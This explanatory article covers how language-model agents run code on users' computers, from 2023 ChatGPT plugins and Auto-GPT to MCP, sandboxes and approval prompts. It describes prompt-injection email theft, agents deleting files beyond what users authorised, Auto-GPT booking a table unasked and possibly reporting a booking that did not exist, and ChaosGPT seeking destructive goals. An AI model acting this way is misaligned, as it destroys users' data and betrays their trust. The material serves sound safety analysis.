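# Should a language model be allowed to write and run code on a user's own computer?

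## How a language model comes to run code on a computer

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot open or delete a file. It can do so only when a programmer connects it to ordinary software, called the host program, which passes text to the model, reads the reply and carries out the actions specified in it. An agent is a language model together with a program that lets it take a series of actions towards a goal. In 2023 OpenAI let ChatGPT users add plugins, extra tools that the assistant usually called in answer to a single message. The same year, hobbyists took up Auto-GPT, an early agent that plans, writes code and runs it in a loop. By 2026 agents that run commands on their users' own machines had become everyday tools for programmers, and people still disagreed about how much freedom to give them.

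Take a small request: "My disk is nearly full. Free some space." A chat assistant with no access to the computer can only give advice. An agent can act, and on a Mac or a Linux machine it might begin with this command:

`du -sh ~/*`

The command prints the size of each item in the user's home folder (the `~`) and changes nothing. A few steps later the agent might come to this one:

`rm -rf ~/old-laptop`

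That deletes the folder `old-laptop` and everything in it without asking for confirmation or moving anything to the wastebasket. The folder might hold the only copy of the user's photographs.

### The execution cycle

The model "never runs anything on its own", in the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers. It emits a structured request, and other software runs the operation. OpenAI's *Local shell* describes the same division: OpenAI's servers return the instructions, and the developer's own program executes them. For the disk request, one pass through the cycle goes like this:

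1. The user sends the request. The host program adds standing instructions and a list of tools, which are functions such as "run this command" or "read this file" that the model may call, and sends all of it to the model as text.
2. The model replies with a request to call the command tool on `du -sh ~/*`. Nothing has happened on the computer yet.
3. The host program checks the request. It may run the command, refuse it or ask the user.
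4. The host program runs the command.
5. The host program adds the output to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. The output shows 60 gigabytes in `old-laptop`.
6. The model replies with its next proposal, perhaps `rm -rf ~/old-laptop`, and the cycle returns to the check.

The cycle ends when the model replies with an ordinary message and no tool request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this design for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where one user message can set off hundreds of tool calls. Bolin also notes that the main product of such an agent is often the changed files on the machine, not the closing message. By the time a user reads "I freed 60 gigabytes", the agent has already made the changes.

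The model's only information about the disk is the text returned in step 5, which here contains folder names and sizes. It doesn't show how much the user values the photographs or whether another copy exists. The model can get those facts only by requesting another look or asking the user.

Step 3 is optional. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents Ark, a small agent built for teaching and research. Its central loop, which takes 18 lines of code, gets the next tool request from the model, runs it, records the output and repeats. The safeguards are in other parts of the program, and the loop would still run if a programmer left them out. Ark works on a temporary copy of the user's project, its file tools reject any path outside that copy, the model cannot choose the command that runs the tests, and the user sees each proposed change before Ark applies it.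 The path limits apply only to the file tools. Ark runs the project's tests directly through the computer's command line, so code inside a test can open any file that the user can.

Ark's standing instructions also tell the model to stay inside the project copy. That instruction affects what the model is likely to propose, but only a check in the host program can stop a proposal from running. Even if a check blocks one command, the model may pursue the same aim with another. When a host program built with Anthropic's software refuses a request, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not go on, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*. In the disk example, the model might next propose emptying a cache, or it might propose `find ~/old-laptop -delete`, which destroys the same photographs. A rule that blocks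 only commands beginning with `rm` would not stop that command.

How much damage a bad proposal can do depends on the answers to four questions, and the systems that people have built since 2023 answer them differently:

1. Where does the code run?
2. What can it reach?
3. Who approves each step?
4. What can the user undo?

### Where the code runs and what it can reach

Local execution means running model-written code on the user's own computer. An operating system decides what a program may do largely by which user is running it. According to Microsoft's documentation, when someone logs on to Windows, the system creates an access token, a record of that person's identity and privileges, and gives a copy to every process that runs on the person's behalf. Mac and Linux systems attach the user's identity to programs in a similar way. A host program that the user starts therefore normally has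 the user's permissions, and so do the commands it launches. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that by default Codex "can do everything the user can do". The operating system applies the same rules to a deletion whether the model proposed it or the user typed it.

An ordinary account usually cannot alter the operating system's own files without an administrator's password, but anyone can restore those files by reinstalling the system. This protection does little for the user's photographs, unfinished work and login keys, which are in the home folder, where the user, and therefore the agent, has almost complete permissions. An agent can do harm there by reading files as well as by deleting them. If a command prints a file of passwords, the host program sends them to the model with the rest of the output, and with Codex the model runs in the cloud.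 A command with network access could send the passwords anywhere.

Hosted execution means running the code on a provider's server, away from the user's files. The model's request can stay the same, as OpenAI's *Shell* describes one format for running commands on the server or on the user's computer. In the hosted version, the command runs in a container, an isolated temporary environment with no outbound network access by default. OpenAI deletes the container's data when it expires. The container in Anthropic's *Code execution tool* has about 5 gigabytes of storage, no internet access and no access to anything outside its working folder. A user's file gets there only if someone uploads it.

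When the two commands run in such a container, `du` reports on a nearly empty folder and `rm` finds no `old-laptop` to delete, so the photographs are safe but the user's disk is as full as before. Hosted execution protects the laptop by preventing the model's code from reaching the user's files, which also rules out any job that has to change those files in place. This restriction hardly matters for a calculation on one uploaded spreadsheet. The uploaded data is still at some risk. OpenAI warns that if a developer gives the container network access, text fetched from outside could lead the model to send the user's data out.

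Developers can also give one model both kinds of execution at once. Anthropic warns that Claude then sometimes picks the wrong tool or acts as if the two environments shared files. Deleting a whole folder to start afresh is routine in a container, but the same command on the user's laptop could destroy files they need.

A third arrangement runs the code on the user's computer but with only some of the user's permissions. A sandbox is a limit, enforced outside the model, on which files, programs and network addresses its code can reach. The idea is much older than language models. NIST's *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, takes one of its definitions from a March 2000 bulletin, in which an untrusted application runs in a controlled environment with only essential permissions. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a cloud version of Codex that runs in isolated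 containers and a local version whose limits the operating system enforces. Some agents have no such limits. Valente lists OpenCode, a popular open-source agent, among those that pass commands straight to the local command line.

A sandbox could let the agent read the whole home folder but change files only in `Downloads`. The `du` command would work, but the `rm` command would fail with an error, however the model came to propose it and whether or not the user was paying attention. The sandbox would also block the deletion if `old-laptop` really were junk, and the user would have to lift the limit or delete it by hand.

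### Who approves, and what the user can undo

An approval prompt lets the user allow or refuse one proposed action before it runs. A host program can skip the prompt for commands covered by an allow rule, a stored setting that permits a whole class of commands. A sensible rule for the disk request would allow `du` but still require approval for every `rm`. Some products use a second model, called an automated reviewer, to allow or block actions in the user's place, and some let the user turn approval off.

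Asking the user for approval every time produces too many prompts. On ten small programming tasks, Ark averaged about seven tool calls and 23 seconds per task. Ark asks the user only before it applies a change, but if it had asked before every call, the user would have seen a prompt roughly every three seconds. Wiesen writes that before OpenAI built a sandbox for Codex on Windows, users had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or let everything run without approval or restriction. Many prompts in a row also wear down the user's attention, which is known as approval fatigue.

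Even an attentive user may not be able to judge a command. A user who remembers what is in `old-laptop` will refuse the deletion, but one who has forgotten, or who cannot read the command, has little to rely on except the model's own description of what it is doing.

Whether the user can reverse a step depends partly on which tool the model called. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves the state of files as it edits them, so the user can return to an earlier point in the session. This covers changes made through the agent's file-editing tools, but not files changed or removed by a command such as `rm`. Anthropic tells users not to treat the feature as a replacement for version control, the software programmers use to keep a permanent history of their files. If the agent spoils a document through the editing tool, the user can restore the old text in seconds, but they can recover the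 deleted photographs only if they made a backup. Ark's temporary copy gives more thorough protection, at least for a programming project, because the original stays untouched throughout, but the method is poorly suited to freeing disk space. Neither a copy nor a backup helps if a password has already been sent from the machine.

### Four causes of harm

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four possible reasons for a model to take a dangerous action, and any of them could lead it to propose the same `rm` command to delete the photographs.

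The model may overstep while trying to help. The user wants to free up space by deleting cache files, but the model deletes `old-laptop` because the folder is large, perhaps even after finding that it is full of photographs. The user would never have agreed to this. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour and considers it tricky to catch, because it looks like reasonable problem-solving but goes beyond what the user authorised.

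A model makes an honest mistake when it is wrong about what its action will affect. The name `old-laptop` suggests leftovers that exist somewhere else, and nothing in a list of names and sizes contradicts that. Willison (2026), for example, quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that the company's GPT-5.6 model had deleted files unexpectedly. Usually the model had tried to point `$HOME`, the setting that holds the location of the user's home folder, to a temporary folder, and had then deleted the real home folder by mistake. Most of these cases occurred when Codex had full access and no sandbox.

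Prompt injection happens when a model wrongly treats an outsider's text in a web page, file or message as an instruction. For example, while looking for things to delete, the agent might open a text file that the user once downloaded, in which a stranger has written that any clean-up program should remove `old-laptop` first. The host program returns the file's contents to the model in the same stream of text as everything else. The NCSC, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Programmers can remove the cause of SQL injection because a database can keep instructions separate from data. But a language model only predicts the next piece of text and doesn't make that distinction, and the NCSC thinks it very possible that no one will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

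Last, the model may pursue a goal of its own, which researchers call misalignment. It might, for instance, delete the folder to erase records of its earlier actions. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it did not currently see this in practice, though it tests for misalignment in every model it releases. Approval prompts would probably help least here, because a model working against the user could split the harm into commands that each look routine. A sandbox restricts the agent however routine its commands look, but the agent could still damage anything the user has allowed it to change.

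## ChatGPT plugins: code on OpenAI's servers and on users' own machines

On March 23, 2023, OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to outside services through plugins. The first came from companies such as Expedia, Instacart, KAYAK and Slack, according to OpenAI's launch post, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023). OpenAI also built two plugins, a web browser and a code interpreter, and ran the interpreter on its own servers. Outside developers soon began using the same plugin system to run model-written code on their own computers.

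### What happened in a plugin call

A plugin in 2023 was a web service described by two files, a manifest and an API description. The manifest gave the plugin's name, one description for people and another for the model, the login method, and the address of the API description. The API description listed the requests the service accepted and the data each one needed. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) includes both files for KAYAK, a travel search site. The manifest describes the plugin to the model as a way to search flights, stays and rental cars. The API description lists an operation called `searchFlights`, which takes the traveller's origin and other details.

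Suppose a user had enabled this plugin and asked for a flight from Boston to Lisbon. ChatGPT would already have included the plugin's description and operations in a message to the model that users could not see, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in the forum thread *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?* The model would judge from the description whether the plugin would help, choose `searchFlights` and fill in the fields. It could also add details the user had not typed, such as their country and state. ChatGPT would send the request to KAYAK, whose own software would run the search, and the model would turn the result into an answer.

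Once a user enabled a plugin, the model decided when to call it and what to send it. OpenAI required a confirmation step for requests that might alter a user's data, but left each plugin's developer to build it.

### Why OpenAI kept the code on its own servers

The code interpreter let the model write Python programs and run them in a sandbox on OpenAI's servers. A session lasted as long as the conversation, up to a time limit, so later code could build on earlier results. Users could upload files and download the finished work. OpenAI capped each session's computing resources, provided only temporary disk space and blocked the code from reaching the internet.

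OpenAI wrote that its main concern was keeping model-written code from having "unintended side-effects in the real world". It acknowledged that the lack of internet access made the sandbox less useful, but called the restriction "the right initial tradeoff". The model was supposed to use plugins to get anything it needed from outside. OpenAI's browser plugin was also limited, since it could fetch web pages but not submit forms.

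In this design, the model could write and run any code in the interpreter but could not access anything outside it. Plugins gave the model access to outside systems, but only through operations that a developer had listed in advance. Several developers built plugins whose listed operation was "run this command", which let the model run any code outside the interpreter too.

### Plugins that ran code on the developer's own machine

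OpenAI designed plugins to call a company's servers, but a server is a program that answers requests, and it can run on a laptop. Developers could test plugins through an option in the plugin store called "Develop your own plugin". For OpenAI's sample plugin, they entered `localhost:5003` there, according to instructions quoted in the forum thread *Error on plugins quickstart*; `localhost` is the name a computer uses for itself. Anyone OpenAI had admitted from its developer waitlist could install a plugin this way before OpenAI had verified it.

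People gave ChatGPT a command line before plugins existed. greshake's *Alice*, written before OpenAI offered programmers an official connection to ChatGPT, added text at every step to get the model to respond as though it could operate a computer. The user typed a request, such as to look for a file called `trash.txt` and delete it if it was there, and the model replied with one or more commands. The user could accept, skip or deny these commands. The program ran the accepted ones in order and returned the output so that the model could fix errors or report back. *Alice* worked poorly because ChatGPT invented terminal output, repeatedly replied that it had no access to a computer and did badly on tasks with many steps. greshake told users to check every command, and thought ChatGPT could not escape a sandbox because it failed at complex tasks, but this gave no assurance about later versions.

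Dangermode, by Kyle Kelley, connected ChatGPT to a live session of IPython, an interactive form of Python popular with data analysts. The model could run any code in the session and read the value of any variable. Kelley warned in capital letters that users were letting an AI run code with their own permissions, and called it "extremely dangerous" to run the plugin on a public server. He recommended using Docker, which runs software in containers, away from the user's files, but also explained how to install Dangermode without it, for anyone "feeling brave". The instructions describe no approval prompt for individual snippets, so the container was the only safeguard.

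Dave Hulbert's *Pandora* (2023) went further, giving ChatGPT three operations: run a shell command, write a file, and fetch a guide with advice on using the other two. Hulbert calls it "little more than a PHP file that executes what ChatGPT sends to it". Pandora ran in a Docker container too, and the user could share chosen project folders with it. But Hulbert also gave the container control over Docker itself, so that ChatGPT could start and manage other containers. He warns that the model could therefore create a new container with the computer's entire disk attached. It would need one command to start that container and another to delete the `old-laptop` folder from inside it. Hulbert thought this unlikely unless the user asked for it, but the container would not have prevented it. A cautious user could remove the Docker access by editing the start-up script.

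Two optional features of Pandora were designed more carefully. Running commands directly on the user's computer, outside any container, required a small separate server that worked only on Macs and required confirmation each time. Another server let the user type a password into a pop-up window, which passed it to the container without sending it to OpenAI. The password stayed out of the chat unless a later command printed it.

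Hulbert's instructions compare Pandora with OpenAI's interpreter. Pandora could use the internet and any software, it didn't time out and remove the user's files, and it worked on local files that the user could edit at the same time. In one example, ChatGPT installs a video tool and resizes a video. The interpreter seemed a bit faster, worked on a phone, displayed images better and kept a single Python session running between calls. Pandora helped most with a folder of large videos or a half-finished program, which the interpreter's users would have had to upload, then download again after each round of changes. Most of Pandora's advantages came from removing restrictions that OpenAI had imposed deliberately.

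DesktopGPT, a Mac program that its developer renamed ChatPC in June 2023, gave ChatGPT much less freedom. According to *ChatPC*, the developer's thread on OpenAI's forum, the user chose which folders ChatGPT could see and set separate read and write permissions for each. To control other applications, ChatGPT could run only scripts that the user had added and approved. If the user had given it access only to `Downloads`, ChatGPT could not have deleted `old-laptop` unless an approved script could do so.

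The developer wanted a place in the public plugin store, but OpenAI pushed back because it could not verify that the Mac program was safe. The developer replied that OpenAI had accepted plugins that needed browser extensions, which can also be malicious. OpenAI's worry was reasonable, since a manifest and an API description do not show what a program on someone's Mac will do with a request. Still, OpenAI held up the plugin with the most careful permissions while any developer on the programme could install Dangermode or Pandora through the testing option. One user in the thread argued that the choice belonged to users, who would be opening up only their own hard drives. This argument is fair for a hobbyist's spare laptop but weaker for a computer that also holds an employer's files or a client's records. In September 2023 the developer stopped work on the plugin and turned ChatPC into a separate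 application. The next month, the developer added a setting that made chosen actions wait for approval.

In another experiment from 2023, Marco Castignoli used JavaScript to give ChatGPT access to a whole computer. VideoGamer's *Someone just made a ChatGPT plugin that lets AI take over* reports that the plugin could open local files, control the keyboard and mouse and start applications. When a Reddit user asked about safeguards, Castignoli answered that there were none, but described checking the code before it ran and being ready to shut down the process, in a reply quoted in WePC's *Will AI take over your PC through ChatGPT Plugin?*. Castignoli found it "really scary" to see a new browser tab open by itself and decided not to release the plugin. Close watching by its author may be enough for a short experiment, but a stranger who downloaded the plugin would have given ChatGPT the same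 access without understanding the code as well.

Open Interpreter, an open-source alternative to OpenAI's interpreter, asks users to approve code before it runs. It works in the user's terminal and can use models from several companies. Willison (2024), in *open-interpreter*, asked it to find the largest files on his desktop. It displayed Python code, waited for him to type "y" or "n", then ran the code directly on his computer and listed the files. Willison warned that much could go wrong if a user did not review the code carefully before pressing "y". The developers were working on a mode that scans code for dangerous patterns, but he thought a sandbox would be much more robust, though he noted that sandboxing Python is still very difficult.

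Open Interpreter's safety page lists the model's own training among the main protections, because GPT-4 refuses to run `rm -rf /`, a command to delete everything on the disk. That training helps only with commands that are always dangerous. `rm -rf ~/old-laptop` is an ordinary command, and whether it does harm depends on what the folder contains. The page adds that some models have little or no safety training. Users can also turn off the confirmation with the `--auto-run` setting, and the project doesn't guarantee safety.

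### Whether it helps that a person starts each exchange

One reply to Castignoli's post defended plugins by saying, "Unprompted action by the AI is vastly different than prompted." OpenAI's launch post had also described plugins as acting on a user's explicit request. On this view, a plugin is safe because nothing happens until someone types a message, whereas Auto-GPT continues from one step to the next by itself.

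The argument has some force, because someone who has just typed a message is probably still at the keyboard and may notice if a strange window opens. But the message determines only when the activity begins, not how many calls follow or what they do.

In May 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated that a web page could make ChatGPT use plugins in ways the user had not requested. As Willison (2023) recounts in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Rehberger asked ChatGPT only to open a web page with a plugin called WebPilot. The page contained a prompt injection. ChatGPT then used a second plugin, Zapier, to fetch the latest email from a Gmail account, and called WebPilot again to send the contents to another web address. Rehberger did not publish the text of the injection. His demonstration is evidence that the attack was possible in 2023, but not of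 how often such attacks happened.

ChatGPT can also make several plugin calls after one message when no attacker is involved. Another developer in the ChatPC thread had built a plugin, AutoEditr, that let ChatGPT edit files in one folder, run tests on the code and use the error messages to make further edits. The developer found it useful but reported that it "often goes crazy", rewriting the wrong thing or adding software that nobody wanted. The developer watched it work and kept backup files.

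Counting calls is in any case a poor measure of risk when one call can carry any command. Take this line:

`du -sh ~/* && rm -rf ~/old-laptop`

It measures the folders and then deletes one of them in a single call, so the user has no chance to read the measurements and object. A single command can also download a program and start it, or schedule a job that runs every night. The computer then carries out these tasks without a message from anyone. The KAYAK plugin could do none of this, however many times the model called it, because KAYAK had listed no such operation.

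A confirmation step before each consequential call would have addressed much of this, and OpenAI required one but enforced the rule weakly. Iqbal and colleagues examined 268 plugins from the store in June and July 2023 and found numerous cases in which a plugin could potentially attack users or other plugins. They called the review process frail, but did not claim that the developers meant harm. Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, a security researcher's post, found approved plugins that still acted for users without the required confirmation, and argued that OpenAI should build the protection into ChatGPT instead of relying on every developer to provide it.

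Some of the safety in 2023 came from the models' weakness. greshake found that ChatGPT rarely planned a second round of commands when the first one failed. Agents such as Codex no longer have that limit.

### From plugins to local tool servers

The first plugin system did not last long. In June 2023 Willison reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said plugins had not yet found product-market fit. Willison used OpenAI's browser and code interpreter every day but had not kept using any plugin from an outside developer. OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations on March 19, 2024 and ended existing ones on April 9, according to dates quoted in the forum post *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*. The store then had just over 1,000 plugins, according to Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins*. OpenAI replaced plugins with GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that could also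 call outside services.

The hosted interpreter outlived the plugins. By January 2026 it could run shell commands and programs in about ten more languages, as Willison (2026) found in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*. It could also install extra software through a channel that OpenAI controlled, though its code still could not open connections to the internet. OpenAI relaxed that restriction in ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks released in July 2026. The hosted version of Work has internet access, while the container in ordinary ChatGPT still blocks outgoing connections, according to a summary on news.baeke.info (2026) of Willison's later tests. OpenAI now also offers what Pandora's users wanted, a local mode in which Work operates directly on the user's machine, across files and applications, as Latent Space's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*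 describes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) specify that it does so with the user's permission.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is the successor to the localhost plugin for other developers' tools. It is a common format for connecting agents to programs, called servers, that offer them tools. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), a paper on the security of these servers, describes a sequence much like KAYAK's in 2023. The main difference is that the host program gets the tools' names and descriptions from the server itself when it connects.

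An MCP server can run on a remote computer or on the user's own. *AgentBound* (2025), which proposes ways to restrict such servers, gives the example of an agent with two of them, one that reads and writes files on the local disk and one that fetches web pages. This lets a programmer's agent look up documentation while it works on code. It also recreates the conditions of Rehberger's email attack, because one server brings in text written by strangers and the other can read and change the user's files.

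The protocol's specification warns that tools "represent arbitrary code execution", and the documentation for local servers notes that a server runs with the user's account permissions. Both warnings appear in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find unapproved agents on their computers. They amount to what Kelley had written about Dangermode, but the scale is very different. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) sorted about 177,000 MCP tools published since November 2024 into those that only read or reason about information and those that also change something outside the model. The second group rose from 27% to 65% of usage by February 2026. The study measures usage by downloads rather than by how often agents call each tool, and its figures include servers that don't run on the user's computer.

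OpenAI has brought back the word "plugin" for packages that build on this protocol. In July 2026 it opened a new plugin directory for ChatGPT and Codex. A plugin can now contain written instructions for the model, an MCP server or both, according to OpenAI's *Plugin architecture*. *Package your plugin* explains how a developer can include a server that starts with a command on the user's machine, without needing a testing option. Users can switch the server off, limit which of its tools the model may call and set an approval rule for each tool. Codex also does not run commands that a plugin sets to run automatically, at moments such as the start of a session, until the user has reviewed and trusted them.

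These settings put the approval step in the host program, as Embrace The Red recommended in 2023. They control the model's calls to the server's tools but don't by themselves restrict the server, which is another developer's program and runs with the user's permissions even before the model calls a tool. KAYAK's 2023 plugin code ran on KAYAK's own computers, so users didn't have to trust it with their files.

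## Auto-GPT: an agent that plans, writes code and runs it in a loop

Toran Bruce Richards, a software developer in Edinburgh, published Auto-GPT on March 30, 2023, a week after OpenAI announced plugins. It was a free, open-source program that ran on the user's own computer. The user entered goals once, and the program repeatedly called GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to choose the next action until the model signaled that it had finished or the user stopped the program.

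An early version of Auto-GPT's instructions described a program that "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth". Within weeks, the developers had widened the program's purpose to any goal the user chose, and it had become the top trending project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

### From a goal to a command

The user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. The host program put these into a long set of instructions and sent them to GPT-4. A programmer who posts as stevenic copied the instructions into a post on OpenAI's forum, *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, and spent a night feeding them to GPT-4 by hand.

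The instructions listed 20 commands. Some let the model write, read, search for and delete files. Others let it run a Google search, open a web page, run a Python file or write tests for a program. The model could also post a tweet or start other agents, which ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5, to handle small jobs.

Every reply had to follow a fixed format. For a user who wanted to clear out duplicate files, a reply might look like this:

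```
{
  "thoughts": {
    "text": "I need to know what is in the folder.",
    "reasoning": "I can't pick out copies without a list.",
    "plan": "- list the files\n- find the copies\n- delete them",
    "criticism": "Similar names may not mean identical files.",
    "speak": "I will list the files first."
  },
  "command": {"name": "search_files", "args": {"directory": "downloads"}}
}
```

The host program extracted the command from the model's reply and ran it once the user approved. It saved the reply and the command's output, added both to the next message and asked GPT-4 to choose another command. The user could read the model's "thoughts" before approving. The thoughts also seemed to help the model, since stevenic ran into problems after removing the reasoning field, though the criticism field seemed less useful.

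Auto-GPT's model had to name a command in every reply, so the loop continued unless it chose `task_complete`, whereas Codex's model could end the cycle with an ordinary message. The instructions told Auto-GPT's model to make decisions "without seeking user assistance", and none of its 20 commands let it ask the user a question. If it could not tell whether a file mattered, it had to look further or guess. A replacement prompt written by stevenic included an `ask` command.

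In stevenic's test, the goal was to write a short story about flowers. The model first searched the web for the meanings of different flowers. It then started a second agent to think of story ideas, but Auto-GPT didn't pass on the search results, so stevenic had to add a field for them. The model wrote a Python program to pick the idea that another agent had rated highest, though it could have made that choice in its own reply. Its plan also included tweeting the finished story to the user, although the goal was only to write one.

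### Approving one step, several steps or none

By default, Auto-GPT stopped after each action and waited for the user. In the early version, the user typed "NEXT COMMAND" to let it continue. By April 2023, according to Auto-GPT's instructions, the user typed `y` instead. The user could also quit by typing `n`, or write feedback for the model.

The April version let the user approve several steps in advance. Typing `y -10` authorised the next ten commands before the model had chosen them. Unlike an allow rule, this limited the number of commands but not their kind, so any of the ten could run a web search or delete a folder.

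Continuous mode removed the prompts. The developers marked it with a skull, called it "potentially dangerous" and warned that the agent might run forever or "carry out actions you would not usually authorise". The user could stop it by pressing Ctrl+C. A later version of Auto-GPT also let the user set a maximum number of continuous steps, but this still gave the user no chance to refuse a particular step.

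According to *Usage*, a page of Auto-GPT's documentation, the user could also type `S` to make the agent check its latest action against its goals, at extra cost. This might catch a step unrelated to those goals, but it would be less likely to catch a harmful deletion when the goal was to delete files.

The instructions ended with a disclaimer that anyone using the program accepted all its risks, including data loss and system failure, and was "solely responsible for any decisions and actions taken" on the basis of its output. That is reasonable to ask of someone who reads each command and types `y` to approve it, but harder to defend for continuous mode, which let the program run unattended.

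### What Auto-GPT could reach

Auto-GPT's default settings were more cautious than its reputation suggested. A 2023 settings file turns off shell commands, the kind typed at a command line, and confines file commands to one folder, the workspace. In a version of the code from the same year, Python files run in a Docker container that can read the workspace but not change it. The code doesn't cut off the container's internet access.

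If the user turned on shell commands, they ran outside that container. They started in the workspace but could reach any folder that the user's account could open. According to AutoGPT's *Configuration*, later versions blocked two shell commands by default, `sudo` and `su`, which are used to act as another user, usually the administrator. Those versions still allowed `rm` by default, so the command that deletes `old-laptop` would have run.

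For tasks that needed high security, the developers recommended a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps programs away from the real one. But a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many members worry about the dangers of AI, had watched someone run Auto-GPT with administrator rights because it would not work otherwise. According to OSV's *CVE-2023-37274* (2023), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, security researchers also got Auto-GPT to run an attacker's code on its host computer in 2023, and the developers fixed the flaw in version 0.4.3.

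### What it did in practice

Each step required another paid call to GPT-4. OpenAI charged at least 3 cents per 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) of input and 6 cents per 1,000 of output. The settings file allowed about 8,000 tokens per call, so a call with 7,000 tokens in and 1,000 out cost 27 cents. The developers wrote that a full day of work on the project could easily cost $20, or about 74 such calls. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, considered accidental charges the most immediate risk of such agents (Kahn, 2023, *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, *Fortune*).

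Users often got very little for their money. Auto-GPT tended to repeat subtasks because it lost track of what it had already done. When one user asked for the dates and prices of a band's concerts, Auto-GPT apparently wrote a program to read the website, saved the program to a file and then could not retrieve it. It also failed to find the right email address for a public figure when *Wired*'s reviewer asked for it.

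A commenter on *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, a LessWrong post from April 2023, had spent several days with Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, a similar agent, and found that they drifted off course even when writing blog posts from a list. The same kind of model stayed on topic in an ordinary chat. The commenter concluded that "constant feedback and corrections from me" had mattered more than expected. If so, removing the user from the loop made the agent less competent as well as less safe.

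The agent sometimes did more than its user asked. In The New Atlantis' *Why I Fired My AI Agent* (2023), Clayton O'Dell, a computer science student, describes asking Auto-GPT to find a well-rated restaurant in Lyon with a table for two. When its searches failed, it rewrote its code, switched search engines and tried again. It then used O'Dell's email address to reserve a table, which he had not requested. The article does not mention whether O'Dell approved that step or whether the restaurant confirmed the booking, so the agent may have reported a reservation that did not exist. AgentGPT, a browser-based version with fewer abilities, answered the same request with a list of restaurants and a link to a booking site.

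O'Dell's tests lasted a couple of hours and cost less than 20 cents in total. At the prices above, that is less than the price of one full-length GPT-4 call, so the agent must have sent short messages or relied mostly on a cheaper model. After reading the warning about continuous mode, O'Dell deleted everything and restarted the computer.

### What ChaosGPT showed

In April 2023 someone set up a copy of Auto-GPT, named it ChaosGPT and gave it five goals: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control people through manipulation, and attain immortality. They also posted a video of it running. ChaosGPT reportedly looked up nuclear weapons, posted insulting tweets about humankind and tried to recruit other GPT agents whose content filters it had bypassed. It got no further, and a LessWrong post called it "too stupid to get very far". One commenter had expected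 it to wander around its goal without making progress, and thought it did even worse.

ChaosGPT showed that anyone who could install Auto-GPT could give it a murderous goal, and that GPT-4's safety training did not reliably stop the model from planning towards it. Another commenter described a similar agent given the goal of making paperclips, a well-known example in AI risk writing. That agent identified the danger and switched to researching AI safety. The commenter warned against taking comfort from this, because the safeguards came from the underlying model and were unreliable.

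But ChaosGPT was not evidence that a model would adopt the goal of destroying humanity by itself, because a person had typed the goals in. That makes it a case of misuse, not misalignment. As noted in an exchange under the post, an agent that arrived at this goal as a step towards some harmless one would have been much stronger evidence. ChaosGPT's incompetence was also poor evidence about the future, since anyone could run the same loop with a better model.

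### Deleting duplicates in four set-ups

Suppose someone's `Downloads` folder is full of duplicate files and they want a model to delete the extra copies. The folder contains `lease.pdf`, a blank lease from a landlord, and `lease (1).pdf`, the signed version. The browser added the "(1)" because the folder already had a file named `lease.pdf`. A program that compares the contents of the two files will keep both, but one that compares only their names may delete the signed lease.

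With OpenAI's hosted interpreter, the user uploads the files and asks the model to remove the duplicates. The model writes a Python program and runs it on OpenAI's server, and may correct and rerun it before replying. If the program deletes the signed lease, only the uploaded copy is lost. The folder on the laptop doesn't change until the user replaces it with the cleaned version.

A local plugin such as Pandora avoids the upload. The user shares `Downloads` with it and sends the same message, and the model can list the files and delete some before it replies. A careless command could delete the only signed lease, and the user would find out from the model's reply, if at all.

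Auto-GPT's default settings would prevent it from opening `Downloads`. The user could copy the folder into the workspace, which would protect the originals, but the copy would use even more disk space. If they instead turn off the workspace restriction and leave shell commands off, the Python container still can't access `Downloads`, so the model can't easily write a program to compare the files' contents. It may go by file names and propose deletions one by one. If it finds 30 apparent duplicates, the user gets 30 prompts. They can save the lease by reading each prompt and refusing when its name comes up, unless they type `y -30` after the first few and approve the rest in advance.

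In continuous mode, the agent works through the same deletions without stopping. The user might see the lease's name scroll past and press Ctrl+C, but by then the file is probably gone. The agent might also do something nobody requested, such as deleting old installers to tidy the folder.

| Set-up | Where the code runs | Who starts each step | Steps between human looks | Outside text that gets in |
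|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted interpreter | OpenAI's server | The user sends a message, then the model may run code several times | All those in one reply, usually a few | The uploaded files |
| Local plugin (Pandora) | A container on the user's computer that can change shared folders | The user sends a message, then the model may make several calls | All those in one reply, with no fixed number | Shared files, anything a command downloads and results from other plugins |
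| Auto-GPT with approvals | The user's computer, with Python files in a container | The model proposes and the user types `y` | One, or as many as the user approved in advance | Local files, search results, web pages and saved results from earlier steps |
| Auto-GPT in continuous mode | The user's computer, with Python files in a container | The model | All of them, unless the user interrupts or has set a limit | The same as with approvals, but nobody checks what the model does in response |

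The user can lose the signed lease if the software has access to files on the laptop, even if it doesn't run in a loop. The plugin could delete the lease in one call after one message, while an agent that looped all night on OpenAI's server would not affect the laptop's copy.

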